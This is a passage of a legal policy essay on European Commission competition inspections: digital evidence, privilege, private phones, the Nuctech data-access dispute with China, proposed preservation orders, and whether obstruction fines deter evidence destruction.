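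This changed little. According to the European Commission, every document it had put on the file fell within the narrower subject anyway, and the same was true when the General Court cut back its inspection of Czech Railways in 2018. Officials may still remember where they saw a document that a court has excluded from the file, and Citron pointed out at the time that the Commission might be able to ask a company for fresh copies in writing.

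The French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché had more success in challenging their inspections. The Commission had inspected them in 2017 because it suspected them of exchanging commercial information, a suspicion based largely on interviews with their suppliers. In October 2020 the General Court rejected their claim that the inspection power in Article 20 was itself unlawful, as debandt's *The General Court clarified the limits of the Commission's powers* reports, but it annulled the inspection decisions for part of the suspected conduct. On appeal in March 2023, the Court of Justice annulled the rest of the decisions. The Commission had not recorded the interviews as the rules require, so it could not use them to show that it had grounds for suspicion.

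The supermarkets won because officials had not properly recorded their interviews with suppliers, and the judgment does not mean that the suspicion was unfounded. But the recording requirement is sensible, because a judge has little to check the suspicion against if officials keep only their own notes of what a supplier told them.

In July 2025, the General Court annulled the part of the Michelin inspection decision that covered the period before 16 January 2019, for which the Commission had no sufficiently serious evidence. The Commission therefore cannot use evidence from the inspection that relates to that period, according to the European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025). A date limit is at least practical for copied data, since software can sort most emails by date.

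For the later period, the Commission needed only plausible evidence that the tyre makers might have colluded. Michelin could not defeat the inspection by offering an innocent explanation because, as the law firm Ashurst notes, such explanations matter only when the Commission decides whether to punish a company. This is reasonable, since the purpose of an inspection is to find out which explanation is right. Later in 2025, the General Court also dismissed a challenge by the drinks maker Red Bull to the Commission's inspection of the company.

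### Letters from lawyers

Copying a mailbox also copies any legal advice in it. In 1982, in a case brought by the zinc producer AM&S Europe, the Court of Justice recognised legal privilege for a company's communications with an independent lawyer, if they served the company's defence. In 2010 the Court rejected an attempt by the chemicals group Akzo Nobel to extend this protection to its in-house lawyers, because the Court considered an employee less independent than an outside lawyer.

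Inspectors can put a disputed paper letter in its own envelope. If the company claims that even a glance at the letter would reveal privileged content, the inspectors seal it unread. They may not open it until the Commission has formally rejected the claim and the company has had time to go to court.

A hard drive may contain thousands of such letters. The European Commission describes three ways of dealing with them. Inspectors can leave out a whole folder if the company gives a good enough reason, use search terms to move likely legal correspondence into a separate folder, or tag possible items for the team leader to review with someone from the company. Searching for lawyers' names works well for messages to and from a law firm, but it will miss an email in which a manager pastes the firm's advice into a note to a colleague. A company representative would have to notice that email on the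 screen.

Representatives of the ethanol producer Alcogroup could have used this safeguard but chose not to watch the digital review. Alcogroup later challenged the Commission's handling of its privileged documents and its refusal to suspend the investigation. The General Court found the challenge inadmissible, and Alcogroup lost its appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Alcogroup and Alcodis v European Commission* (2019) classes a refusal to suspend an investigation as a preparatory decision, which a company can normally contest only together with the final decision.

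### Private phones

A sales manager's phone may contain family photographs, private chats and a record of where the manager has been, which a filing cabinet usually does not. This makes it hard to accept, for phones, the European Commission's 2018 statement that digital data posed the same privacy and confidentiality challenges as paper. Inspectors claim the right to look at private phones used for work, and also at a phone that its owner describes as purely private, to check that this is true.

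The company is supposed to tell the inspectors which files contain the most sensitive information, such as data about health, religion or sex life. The European Commission will then "endeavour" to review those files separately. Employees have to rely on their employer to raise the issue. The supermarket group behind Intermarché objected in court to the copying of its employees' private data and the Commission's refusal to return it. The General Court declared that part of the case inadmissible in 2020, according to Debrecen Sun's *The General Court's decision on French undertakings in the distribution sector*.

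EU judges gave two rulings on private devices in the summer of 2026. The media groups Vivendi and Lagardère lost the first case on 3 June. The Commission suspected Vivendi of taking control of Lagardère before it had permission, and had sent both companies written requests for almost four years of messages. The requests included WhatsApp, SMS, Telegram and Signal messages on personal devices that named staff had used for business at least once. If one message contained a keyword, the company had to produce the entire conversation for the period. The General Court accepted that this seriously interfered with private life but considered it justified, partly because the requests targeted named senior people and the Commission has to keep the data confidential. Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds European Commission's sweeping demand for messages in Vivendi/Lagardère* (2026) notes that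 the Commission formalised some of the safeguards only after the companies had gone to court. Vivendi has announced an appeal.

In the Portuguese case, the Court of Justice was stricter, ruling on 16 July that intrusive searches of phones and computers require independent approval. Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2026) adds that business emails count as protected communications even if the employer has banned private use of the mail system. Investigators must also base their search keywords on the subject of the inspection, and employees, not only the company, must be able to obtain redress in court afterwards.

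Law firms disagree slightly about what the ruling covers. Schoenherr says approval is needed for employees' own devices but not for company devices on which private use is forbidden. Van Bael & Bellis assumes that a court review afterwards is enough for company phones that employees may also use privately, which many people have. But the Court of Justice of the EU was concerned about what the data can reveal about a person's life, and a company phone full of private messages reveals just as much as a personal one.

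Van Bael & Bellis also think the Commission need not change its practice, since it does not "seize" devices, but this seems too optimistic. The Court required approval for access to the data, and an inspector who makes a forensic copy of an employee's phone and searches it has that access, even if the employee gets the phone back an hour later. The Commission could still argue that its procedure has enough safeguards, but no independent body approves the search of a particular phone in advance.

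### Searching before suspecting

In a traditional search, officials decide where to look based on what they already suspect. The companies argue more generally that officials who copy everything hold all the data before they know what is relevant, and can then use it to form the suspicion that should have justified the search. Nexans' lawyers made a version of this argument in 2009. According to The Global Legal Post, the General Court used the phrase "fishing expedition" about the inspection of Nexans. However, it was criticising the breadth of the inspection decision, not the copying.

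The courts reply that the Commission must still have its grounds before it adopts the inspection decision, and the supermarket and Michelin judgments show that the courts check this. Copying comes afterwards and is only a technical step. The documents that matter are those that reach the case file, and the company can see and contest them before the Commission wipes the rest.

French companies have a stronger complaint, because the French authority seizes data in bulk and returns privileged correspondence later. The law firm Soulier Avocats objects that returning a letter only partly makes up for having taken it. The authority argues that mass seizure is the only way to protect the authenticity of the data. But the Commission exports individual emails, and investigators can compute a hash for a single email as easily as for a whole drive. Protecting authenticity is a good reason to copy a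 whole drive at first, but not a reason to keep all of it.

In the Michelin case, the Commission's suspicion came from a mass search of public earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. Before the inspection, it had screened "hundreds of thousands" of these calls for signs that companies were signalling their prices to competitors. The General Court approved of this, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance*. Because the calls were public, screening them did not intrude on anyone in the way that copying a hard drive does.

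The courts' reply is convincing for the start and end of an inspection, because it starts with a reasoned decision that can be reviewed and ends with a signed list of documents. The reply is less convincing for the search in between, which the company can only watch. The Commission could solve much of this problem by logging every search term. The log could be sealed if necessary, and a judge could open it if the company later claimed that the inspectors had searched outside the inspection's subject.

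## Data held outside the premises: Nuctech and the planned preservation orders

The cable makers' hard drives were in the building when the inspectors arrived, but many companies now keep their email and shared files in remote data centres, which may belong to another company or be in another country. An inspection under Regulation 1/2003 still begins with entering premises.

Inspectors can usually read data stored outside the premises they are visiting. They ask for administrator access, someone at the company logs in, and a mailbox opens on a screen in the office. Problems arise when local staff say that they cannot log in, or that the law of the country where the server is located forbids them to hand over its contents. Inspectors also have no site to visit if a company has no premises in the EU.

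The General Court is considering the problem of servers abroad in a case brought by two subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The Commission is preparing a revision of Regulation 1/2003. It has suggested that it might inspect a company's records and order it to preserve data, both without visiting its premises.

### Twenty-one mailboxes

On 23 April 2024 the Commission inspected Nuctech's offices in Warsaw and Rotterdam. According to Clifford Chance's *First appeal against FSR dawn raid* (2024), this was its first unannounced inspection under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR). The FSR, which is separate from competition law, lets the Commission investigate whether support from a non-EU government distorts competition in the EU, for example by helping a company underbid its rivals for public contracts. The FSR's limits on fines for hindering an inspection,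 as given in Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*, match those in Regulation 1/2003.

The inspectors asked for the mailboxes of several employees at the two offices, all of them Chinese citizens. Nuctech refused access, saying the emails were on its parent company's servers in China, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court order highlights the European Commission's extensive dawn raid powers* (2024). The Commission asked Nuctech to suspend any deletion from the mailboxes (a "legal hold"), and repeated its request for the emails after the inspections.

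The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, which represents Nuctech, says in *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) that there were 21 mailboxes and that Nuctech had archived them in China when nobody suspected anything. If so, the emails were out of reach simply because of how the group ran its computers, unlike in the Prague case, where an executive diverted his emails during the inspection.

### What a subsidiary can reach

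Under the FSR, inspectors may ask for information that is "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". Nuctech's subsidiaries say they had no access to the Chinese servers. Regulation 1/2003 has no such wording about accessibility. It lets inspectors examine business records on any medium and does not specify where the medium must be located.

"Accessible" could mean that an employee in Warsaw can open the file today with an ordinary login. A company could then put its records out of reach by changing a few permissions on a server. At the other extreme, the term could cover everything a corporate group holds anywhere, and inspectors could then reach all of the group's files through any subsidiary, even a small sales office.

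A more sensible test might be whether the local office could get the file from headquarters if it needed it for its own business. An office that can get an old contract by asking for it effectively has access to it, and the same should apply to the mailboxes of people who work there. But the inspectors would then need evidence of what the office normally receives, and the parent company could still refuse on the day of the inspection.

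Crofts (2026), in *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*, reports that at a hearing on 14 April 2026 the judges asked Nuctech whether a company's own choice of IT system might undermine the EU's power to investigate foreign subsidies. The question is fair even if Nuctech had innocent reasons for its set-up, because another company might have bad reasons for choosing a similar one.

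### Chinese law as a reason to refuse

Nuctech's other main argument is that handing over the emails would break Chinese law. According to JD Supra's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*, the company relied on provisions of China's Data Security Law, its Personal Information Protection Law and its law on state secrets. These provisions restrict the transfer of data stored in China, and anyone who discloses such data without authorisation may face criminal penalties.

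As VBB describes them, the rules required prior approval from the competent Chinese authority, so they were not an absolute ban. But the state that would decide whether the emails may leave China also has a stake in the company. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* traces control of the two subsidiaries to Tsinghua Tongfang, a company listed in Shanghai, and the European Commission traces the ownership further, to the Chinese government. The Commission also suspects that government of having paid the subsidies.

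This is a good reason for EU judges to be wary of the defence. But an administrator in China who exports a mailbox without the approval Chinese rules require runs the same risk of prosecution whoever owns the company.

### Two refusals and a pending judgment

On 29 May 2024 the two subsidiaries asked the General Court to annul the inspection decision, which the Commission had adopted on 16 April, a week before the inspections. The Official Journal's *Action brought on 29 May 2024* (2024) records the case as T-284/24. They also asked the court to suspend the decision and the requests for data until it had ruled. To get such a suspension, a company must show that its case is plausible and that waiting for the ruling would cause it serious harm that a later victory could not repair.

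In August 2024, the General Court refused to suspend the requests. JD Supra reports that the court did not accept that the subsidiaries lacked access to the Chinese servers, or that a possible conflict with Chinese law justified suspension. *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) cites the case for the broader principle that companies that choose to do business in the EU market generally cannot rely on another country's law to break mandatory EU rules.

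Nuctech appealed (case C-720/24 P(R)) and lost again in March 2025. MLex's *Nuctech loses interim case at EU Court of Justice against subsidy raid* (2025) reports that the judge found the company had not shown an urgent need for a suspension. Nuctech said it accepted the ruling "with disappointment but respect", according to Reuters' *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection*.

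Neither ruling settles whether the Commission was entitled to the mailboxes, but the refusals meant that Nuctech had to choose between complying and risking a fine before that question was answered. According to Crofts, Nuctech said at the April 2026 hearing that it had handed over digital information "under duress". If Nuctech wins, the Commission may have to set that evidence aside, but the judgment cannot undo any breach of Chinese law.

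The General Court heard the case with a larger bench than usual. It does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026. Without waiting for a judgment, the Commission opened an in-depth investigation into Nuctech's subsidies on 11 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Unfair foreign subsidies*.

The judgment will interpret the FSR, so it will not directly settle what inspectors may demand under Regulation 1/2003. But Nuctech also argues that the demand was incompatible with international law, and the court's ruling on that argument would matter for any EU inspection that seeks data held abroad.

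### The Chinese notices

On 15 May 2026, a month after the hearing, China's Ministry of Justice declared the EU's measures against Nuctech an improper exercise of jurisdiction outside EU territory. This was the first use of a State Council decree that had come into force in April. The ministry's notice forbids any organisation or individual to carry out the measures or help with them. The ministry said the EU had demanded "broad and unnecessary information" from Chinese entities, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*. The Commission replied that it was applying standard procedure and treated all companies equally regardless of nationality, according to The Daily Tribune's *China urges non-compliance with EU probe of scanner firm Nuctech*.

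The notice came too late to affect what Nuctech had already handed over. It may matter more for the in-depth investigation, in which the Commission will probably also want information from third parties. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* argues that these third parties are the notice's real targets, since the Commission is unlikely to back down. Mei notes that the Chinese ministries also complained about EU demands on Chinese banks.

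China can put a foreign company on a "Malicious Entity List" for helping with a forbidden measure. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* lists the possible consequences, which include entry bans, seizure of property in China, trade restrictions and fines. Chinese citizens and companies can also sue the foreign company for their losses. A Chinese company that really needs to comply with the foreign measure can apply to the ministry for an exemption, but no public precedent shows when the ministry would grant one.

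Lawyers disagree about whether China has already issued a prohibition order. Squire Patton Boggs calls the May notice one. CMS considers it only a finding that the EU measures are unlawful, and says China has yet to issue a prohibition order, which would name specific addressees and conduct. The difference affects the penalties, because a company that breaches a prohibition order can face a wider set of administrative measures. Either way, the notice itself states that nobody may assist.

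Mei thinks that enforcement against EU companies with no assets in China would be largely symbolic. Nuctech's subsidiaries are more exposed, because their parent company is in China and their employees may want to return there. Mei also points out that EU law has no defence of "foreign sovereign compulsion", under which a company escapes liability because another government forced it to act as it did. The Commission could fine the subsidiaries, and it might treat a refusal to hand over data as a sign that they were hiding a subsidy. It would be less free to draw such a conclusion in a cartel case, where the presumption of innocence applies.

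On 19 August 2026 the ministry issued a second notice, about the Commission's investigation of the Chinese online retailer JD.com. According to CMS's reading, China objects only to extensive demands for information about activities in China and does not dispute that the EU may review the case. Companies have to guess which demands are too extensive, because the notice doesn't specify them.

Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* points out that the EU and its member states, like China, have blocking statutes, which restrict companies' cooperation with certain foreign measures. If a Chinese authority inspected a German carmaker's office in Shanghai and demanded mailboxes from a server in Frankfurt, the EU would probably object too. A broad reading of "accessible" is therefore easier to defend if the EU is ready to accept the same from others, or if the two sides agree on a procedure. Mei notes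 that the EU and China have no such agreement on access to data.

### The Commission's plans for Regulation 1/2003

On 10 July 2025 the Commission invited comments on a revision of the Regulation. In the call for evidence, European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)*, it explained that its investigative tools date from a time of paper records and no longer work as well or as quickly as they should. It proposed three options for the digital age, which it could combine:

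- A free-standing power to order the preservation of "digital and physical information".
- A power to inspect that no longer depends on entering premises or vehicles, and that covers all business records "regardless of the storage location of the data".
- A power to summon people and question them.

The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a presentation to the member states' governments, reports 82 responses. Of these, 21 came from national competition authorities, 29 from companies and business associations, 17 from law firms and lawyers' associations, and only two from consumer organisations. The national authorities broadly supported all three options. The other respondents had mixed opinions and generally wanted safeguards to go with any new power.

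The Commission planned to adopt a formal proposal in the third quarter of 2026. The Council would then adopt the new rules in 2027 or 2028, after consulting the European Parliament. The Commission's competition report for 2025 still gave that date for the proposal, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*. But the Commission appears to have made no proposal by early December, which fits Mayer Brown's forecast of a draft in 2027.

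The Commission has so far described each planned power in a single sentence, in a call for evidence that it calls preliminary. It has not said publicly who could receive a preservation order, how long the order would last or what the fine for ignoring it would be.

### What a preservation order would add

A preservation order would be a decision requiring a company to keep certain data, such as the mailboxes of six named managers and one chat channel since 2022. The company would have to switch off automatic deletion for this data and stop wiping old laptops. No official would have to visit, and the Commission would not see the data until it requested it under another power.

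This makes an order quicker and less intrusive than an inspection. It could also be narrower, because the Commission would name the data in advance instead of copying a whole drive and sorting it later. According to Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026), supporters also expect more legal certainty. That seems plausible, because a company with a list of what it must keep doesn't have to work out what might be relevant.

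A preservation order would help most against automatic deletion. In the fragrance investigation, the Commission adopted one inspection decision on 10 February 2023 and its officials arrived on 7 March. Suppose a company in such a case uses a chat program that deletes messages after 30 days. The oldest surviving message would date from 11 January on the day of the decision, and from 5 February on the day the officials arrived. The program would have deleted more than three weeks of messages while the inspectors prepared their visit, without anyone at the company doing anything wrong.

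But an order sent to the company on 10 February would also have told it about the investigation. The companies and employees in the deletion cases started destroying evidence once they knew officials were interested, and at JobTeam the officials were already in the building. An emailed order gives the same warning, but with no officials there to collect the phones. When investigating a secret cartel, the Commission would therefore have to choose between saving the older messages and keeping its inspection a surprise, unless it could send the order to the cloud provider hosting the data and forbid it to tell its customer. The call for evidence does not mention this possibility.

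Preservation orders seem better suited to investigations that the company already knows about, such as an abuse case that began with a public complaint. They could also help with companies that hold relevant records but are not under suspicion, because those companies have less reason to delete anything and may not know what to keep.

Businesses worry mainly about the cost. Noerr reports that they expect more spending on IT and more administrative work. Keeping six mailboxes for a year is cheap, but it is expensive for a large group to keep every message and backup until the Commission closes a case, which can take many years. It would be even more expensive for a company that trains AI models, because it constantly overwrites enormous files. Preserving data also creates a privacy risk, because the company keeps personal information it would otherwise have deleted, and someone may later steal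 or misuse it.

These arguments support limiting the power more than rejecting it. According to Hogan Lovells, respondents accept that the Commission needs effective tools, provided that "effective" does not come to mean "unbounded". A workable rule could require the Commission to name the people, systems and period covered, set an expiry date, and give reasons for any extension. The company could then challenge an order that goes too far, as it can now challenge an inspection decision.

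A company already has to preserve evidence once it has received an inspection decision, as in the IFF case. But the Commission currently has to order an inspection to create this duty, even if it only wants the company to keep some emails. A fine for breaching a preservation order would also fit the deletion of data better than the existing ground for fining incomplete records. The Commission would have to show what data the order covered and that the company failed to keep that data.

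A legal hold also causes less conflict with foreign law than a demand for copies. If the Chinese parent company had kept the 21 mailboxes intact on its own servers, no data would have left China, and the courts could have decided without time pressure whether the Commission was entitled to read them. Since May 2026, however, even a legal hold might conflict with Chinese law. The Chinese notice forbids assistance with the EU's measures in general terms, which could cover preserving emails at the Commission's request, although China's stated objection is to the transfer of information.

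### The British alternative

In the United Kingdom, companies must preserve evidence even without an order. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, this duty begins when a person knows or suspects that the Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, is investigating or is likely to investigate. From then on, that person must not destroy, conceal or falsify documents that they know or suspect would be relevant.

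The main advantage of a British-style duty is that it can arise without the authority revealing anything. The authority can prepare an inspection in secret, and a company that learns of it is already bound. EU law leaves a gap here, as EPH's case shows. EPH's duty to cooperate began only with the inspection decision, although its spokesman had emailed colleagues about the raid on ČEZ the evening before. A British-style duty might have applied that night.

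We can only say "might" because the spokesman had told a news site that proceedings against EPH would be very surprising. To fine the company, an authority would have to prove that someone there suspected otherwise. The weakness of the British rule is that the company has to judge for itself when a rumour becomes a suspicion and which documents matter, and the authority later has to reconstruct what people thought at the time. A preservation order leaves much less to argue about, because it has a delivery date and lists the data it covers.

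The British duty also does little about automatic deletion at a company that suspects nothing, because it cannot bind people who are unaware of the investigation. A general duty and a preservation order would complement each other. The duty would cover companies that hear about an investigation, and the order would cover cases in which the authority is ready to reveal one. The Commission's call for evidence mentions only the order.

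### Inspecting without going in

The Commission has not described how an inspection without entry would work. Officials might send the decision electronically, ask the IT department for an administrator login, and search the mail system from Brussels. The company's lawyers could follow the search on a shared screen.

Noerr notes that partly remote inspections could reduce travel and interruptions to business. They would also suit companies whose staff mostly work from home, and would let the Commission inspect companies that have no office in the EU.

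The objections in the consultation concern data protection, trade secrets and the rights of defence. Some are fairly easy to answer, because a company can watch a search on a shared screen about as well as it can sitting beside the inspector, and a recording would give a court more to check than it has now.

Remote inspectors would probably find it harder to secure evidence that is not on a central server. An email system can keep a log of deletions, as Microsoft 365 did at JobTeam, and an official can read that log as easily from Brussels as from Esbjerg. But remote inspectors could not take a manager's phone before the manager clears it, or find a notebook in a drawer. The police also cannot help if nobody provides a login. The Commission would have to rely on daily penalties, and the company could keep deleting data while they mount up. For a suspected cartel, a remote search therefore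 looks more useful as an addition to a visit than as a replacement for one.

If inspections covered records wherever they are, officials might be able to reach the files on a manager's home computer over the network without going inside. The Council would have to decide whether officials would still need a national court's permission, as they do to enter the home. The Court of Justice's July 2026 ruling on Portuguese searches suggests that they should, at least for devices that reveal a good deal about someone's private life.

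The new wording would also leave part of the Nuctech problem unsolved. The phrase "regardless of the storage location" concerns where data is stored, but Nuctech's subsidiaries say that they could not access the data. Storage location does not determine access, since an office in Rotterdam may have full access to a server in China and none to one across the street. To address this, the new Regulation would have to specify when a subsidiary must obtain records from its parent company and what happens if the parent refuses.

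Even a clear EU rule would leave the Chinese prohibition in place. The decree is not limited to subsidy investigations, so the ministry could issue a similar notice when the Commission first uses the new power to demand a suspected cartel member's emails from a server in China.

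## Whether the fines deter: the cases compared

Inspections work only if companies fear the fine for obstructing them, and the same would be true of preservation orders. The European Commission says the fine for tampering with records should be high enough that a company gains nothing by tampering to avoid a larger cartel fine. The four fines it has imposed so far are too low to deter this on their own when the cartel fine would be very large. But a company that destroys evidence also risks rivals handing over their own copies and inspectors restoring the data.

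### Four fines in sixteen years

| | E.ON Energie | Suez and Lyonnaise des Eaux | EPH and EPIA | IFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Broken seal | Broken seal | Unblocked email account, diverted emails | Deleted WhatsApp messages |
| Intent | At least negligent | Unintentional, according to the companies | One negligent act, one deliberate | Deliberate |
| Fine | €38 million | €8 million | €2.5 million | €15.9 million |
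| Share of turnover | 0.14% | 0.065% | 0.25% | 0.15% (0.30% before the discount) |
| Cooperation | No credit | Admitted the breach; size of discount unknown | Limited credit, amount unknown | 50% discount |
| Time from breach to decision | 20 months | 13 months | 28 months | 15 months |

The two cases with a deliberate act have the highest fines as a percentage of turnover, even after IFF's discount. The companies that admitted the breach also got their decisions sooner. These are about the only patterns, and they rest on four decisions between January 2008 and June 2024. Leaving out Suez and counting IFF's fine before the discount, the percentages also rose over time, so intent may not explain the difference. EPH, which paid the largest share of its turnover, was also by far the smallest of the four companies.

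A later case makes intent look less important. In September 2025 the Commission fined Eurofield and Unanime Sport for an incomplete reply to a written request for information. It had already warned them about an incomplete reply, and it found that they had been at least negligent. According to White & Case's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request*, the Commission started from 0.3% of their combined turnover, the same rate as for the deliberate deletion at IFF. It then cut the fine by 30% because they accepted liability and supplied the missing documents. The Commission may now be using 0.3% as its usual starting point for obstruction of any kind, but two decisions are not enough to be sure.

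### When destroying evidence pays

The example company, with yearly sales of €10 billion, risks up to €1 billion for a cartel and up to €100 million for obstruction. At the rates in the IFF case, it would pay €30 million for obstruction, or €15 million if it cooperated afterwards. At E.ON's rate, it would pay €14 million.

Suppose the company cares only about fines. It gains from destroying evidence if

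*d* × *C* > *q* × *B*

*C* is the cartel fine, *B* is the obstruction fine, and *q* is the chance that inspectors notice that evidence was destroyed. The variable *d* is the amount by which destroying the evidence lowers the chance of a cartel fine. If the chance falls from 70% to 50%, *d* is 20 percentage points. The next table gives the break-even value of *d*, above which a firm gains by destroying the evidence.

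| Cartel fine | €30 million obstruction fine, certain to be caught | €30 million obstruction fine, caught half the time | €100 million obstruction fine, certain to be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 3 points | 1.5 points | 10 points |
| €200 million | 15 points | 7.5 points | 50 points |
| €50 million | 60 points | 30 points | Never pays |

In the top row, the obstruction fine hardly deters. A single chat in which two sales directors agree on a price could easily be worth more than 3 points, so the company would gain from obstructing even if it were certain to be caught. Raising the obstruction fine to the legal maximum would raise the threshold only to 10 points. The Council set both caps, so the Commission cannot change the ratio between them.

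Advocate General Bot did part of this calculation in the E.ON case. Using the Commission's turnover figures, he put the highest possible cartel fine at €2.7 billion and wrote that this illustrated the "considerable benefit" E.ON could gain from breaking the seal and taking the documents. The €38 million fine is only 1.4% of that amount, which gives a threshold of 1.4 percentage points. The Court of Justice of the European Union also compared the two fines, but only to decide whether €38 million was excessive. The comparison is adequate for that purpose, but it does not show that €38 million was enough to deter, and if anything it suggests that it was not.

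The lower rows are more realistic for most companies, because the 10% is only a ceiling. The Commission bases a cartel fine on sales of the product concerned, but sets an obstruction fine as a percentage of the group's total sales. A large group that fixed the price of one minor product might therefore face a cartel fine of €50 million and an obstruction fine of €30 million. For such a company, deleting messages is not worth the risk unless they are nearly the only evidence. The present fines therefore deter least when a cartel covers most of what a company sells, and customers also have the most to lose in those cases.

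The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If inspectors notice one deletion in four, a €30 million fine deters as much as a €7.5 million fine that is certain to be imposed. The General Court said in the EPH case that deterrence matters more for electronic files than for paper, because a company can hide electronic files quickly, even while the inspectors are in the room.

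### Copies in other hands

The table treats *d* as something the company can estimate. In a cartel it usually can't, because the other members have evidence too.

The best illustration is the Professional Videotapes cartel, in which Sony, Fuji and Hitachi Maxell fixed the prices of tapes used by television stations between 1999 and 2002. When the Commission inspected the three companies in May 2002, one Sony employee refused to answer the inspectors' questions and another shredded documents, according to Agence Europe's *Sony Fuji and Maxell fined almost EUR74 million for price fixing agreement*. The shredding achieved very little, since the inspectors still found what the Commission called "abundant evidence", and Fuji and later Maxell supplied more. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission ended up with detailed descriptions of 11 meetings.

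The Commission raised Sony's fine by 30% for obstruction, to €47.2 million. It cut Fuji's by 40% and Maxell's by 20% for cooperating, to €13.2 million and €14.4 million, according to Budapest Business Journal's *EU fines Sony, Fuji, Maxell for videotape price fixing*. Sony would have paid about €36 million without the increase, and about €22 million with a reduction like Fuji's. Obstruction therefore added about €11 million to Sony's fine, but the difference between obstructing and cooperating as Fuji did was about €25 million. The formula compares destroying evidence with merely keeping it, so it leaves out the discount that a company may also lose by shredding documents on the first morning.

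Suppose the cartel in the example has three other members, and each has an even chance of keeping and handing over enough evidence to prove the cartel. The chance that none of them does so is one in eight, so a deletion that would otherwise have lowered the chance of a cartel fine by 40 percentage points lowers it by only 5. That reduction is still enough to justify a €30 million risk if the cartel fine would be €1 billion, but not if it would be €200 million.

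Members could improve these odds by agreeing to destroy their records together. The makers of cathode-ray tubes, used in older televisions and monitors, seem to have tried this. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission said they had encouraged the destruction of documents to keep their cartels secret. In at least one document that survived, they had written that producers needed to control capacity to avoid competing on price. Philips alone received a fine of more than €313 million. Such an agreement protects the members only if they all keep to it, and one member that confesses can undo it.

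The obstruction fine would not have helped against this routine destruction. A company that shreds its notes after every cartel meeting does so before it has any duty to preserve them, and it has none left to hide or destroy when the inspectors arrive.

### Getting the data back

The inspectors at IFF caught the deletion and restored the messages the same day. A company that expected this every time would have no reason to delete anything, whatever the fine.

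Whether a fine deters deletion depends partly on how often inspectors can restore the data. Suppose that permanently losing the evidence would lower the chance of a €1 billion cartel fine by 30 percentage points, which is worth €300 million to the company. If inspectors catch every deletion but can never restore the data, even the maximum obstruction fine of €100 million is too low. Now suppose they catch 90% of deletions and restore the data in 90% of those cases. The evidence is then permanently lost only 19% of the time, so deleting it is worth €57 million on average. A €30 million fine has an expected cost of €27 million, so deletion still pays, but by much less than if the data could never be restored. At the maximum fine, the expected cost would be €90 million and deletion would no longer pay.

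For the largest cartels, the Commission therefore needs both good forensics and higher fines than it has imposed so far. If it caught 95% of deletions and restored the data in 95% of those cases, a company that deleted evidence would roughly break even at the present fine rate of 0.3%. Both 95% figures are invented, and no published figure shows how often inspectors notice a deletion, but the example shows why a backup outside the company's control may deter more than a doubled fine. The General Court was still right in the EPH case not to excuse a deletion because the data could be recovered. If a company paid no obstruction fine whenever inspectors restored the data, it could delete everything without risking a loss, and it would benefit whenever they failed to notice the deletion or restore the data.

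Daily penalties do not change this sum, but they matter when a company is withholding evidence, for example by refusing to provide the password to a mailbox. At the maximum rate, the company in the example would pay about €500 million if it refused for a year. That is five times the cap on the one-off fine, but only half the cap on the cartel fine.

### Raising the cartel fine instead

The European Commission punished Sony's obstruction by increasing its cartel fine by 30%. It also increased fines for obstruction in two other cartel cases, Industrial Bags and Bitumen, but it lists these precedents without giving the percentages, so they don't show whether 30% is typical.

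An increase of that size can exceed a separate fine. On a cartel fine of €200 million it comes to €60 million, twice what the company in the example would pay at 0.3% of turnover. On a fine of €50 million it comes to only €15 million. If the cartel fine has already reached the cap on the total, 10% of turnover, the Commission cannot add anything, so the increase has no effect on the companies with the most to gain from destroying evidence.

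The Commission has to prove the cartel before it can apply the increase, so the increase also falls only on those who tried to destroy the evidence and failed. A separate fine for obstruction does not depend on proving the cartel. The Commission closed its investigation of the French water companies for lack of evidence, according to PYMNTS, but it had already fined Suez and its subsidiary €8 million for the broken seal. Nobody has shown that the missing evidence was behind the sealed door. If it was, the fine was small compared with the benefit of keeping that evidence from the inspectors.

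### Who does the deleting

In practice an individual decides whether to obstruct, sometimes within minutes, and the Commission cannot fine that individual. The example so far leaves this out by treating the company as one person weighing two fines. Fieldfisher foresaw after the E.ON decision that employees involved in a competition violation might obstruct an inspection to protect themselves. A sales director who expects to lose their job over a chat with a competitor gains personally from deleting it, while the company's shareholders pay the €30 million.

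A higher company fine affects such a person only indirectly, by giving the company more reason to train staff, collect phones quickly and dismiss anyone who deletes data. These measures probably help with employees who would otherwise panic, but less with someone who already expects to be dismissed.

Some national authorities can fine individuals. In September 2024 the Greek competition authority fined the energy company Motor Oil Hellas €9.2 million and its chief executive €50,000 because inspectors were refused entry to the chief executive's office, according to Plesner's *Uptick in fines for obstruction of dawn raids*. The company has contested the decision, arguing that the office is private property that happens to be in the same building as its headquarters. The authority has apparently dropped the underlying competition case. The chief executive of a large company is unlikely to care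 more about €50,000 than about their career, so being named in the decision may matter more than the amount of the fine.

Companies also cannot always rely on their lawyers to prevent obstruction. Plesner describes an inspection of the French food group Loste, where a legal director told the officials that the head of the group was not on the premises, although the director had just seen him there and warned him about the inspection. The head of the group later claimed that he had been in the United Kingdom on business. The French authority fined three of the group's companies €900,000 in October 2024.

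### Four false answers at Kingspan

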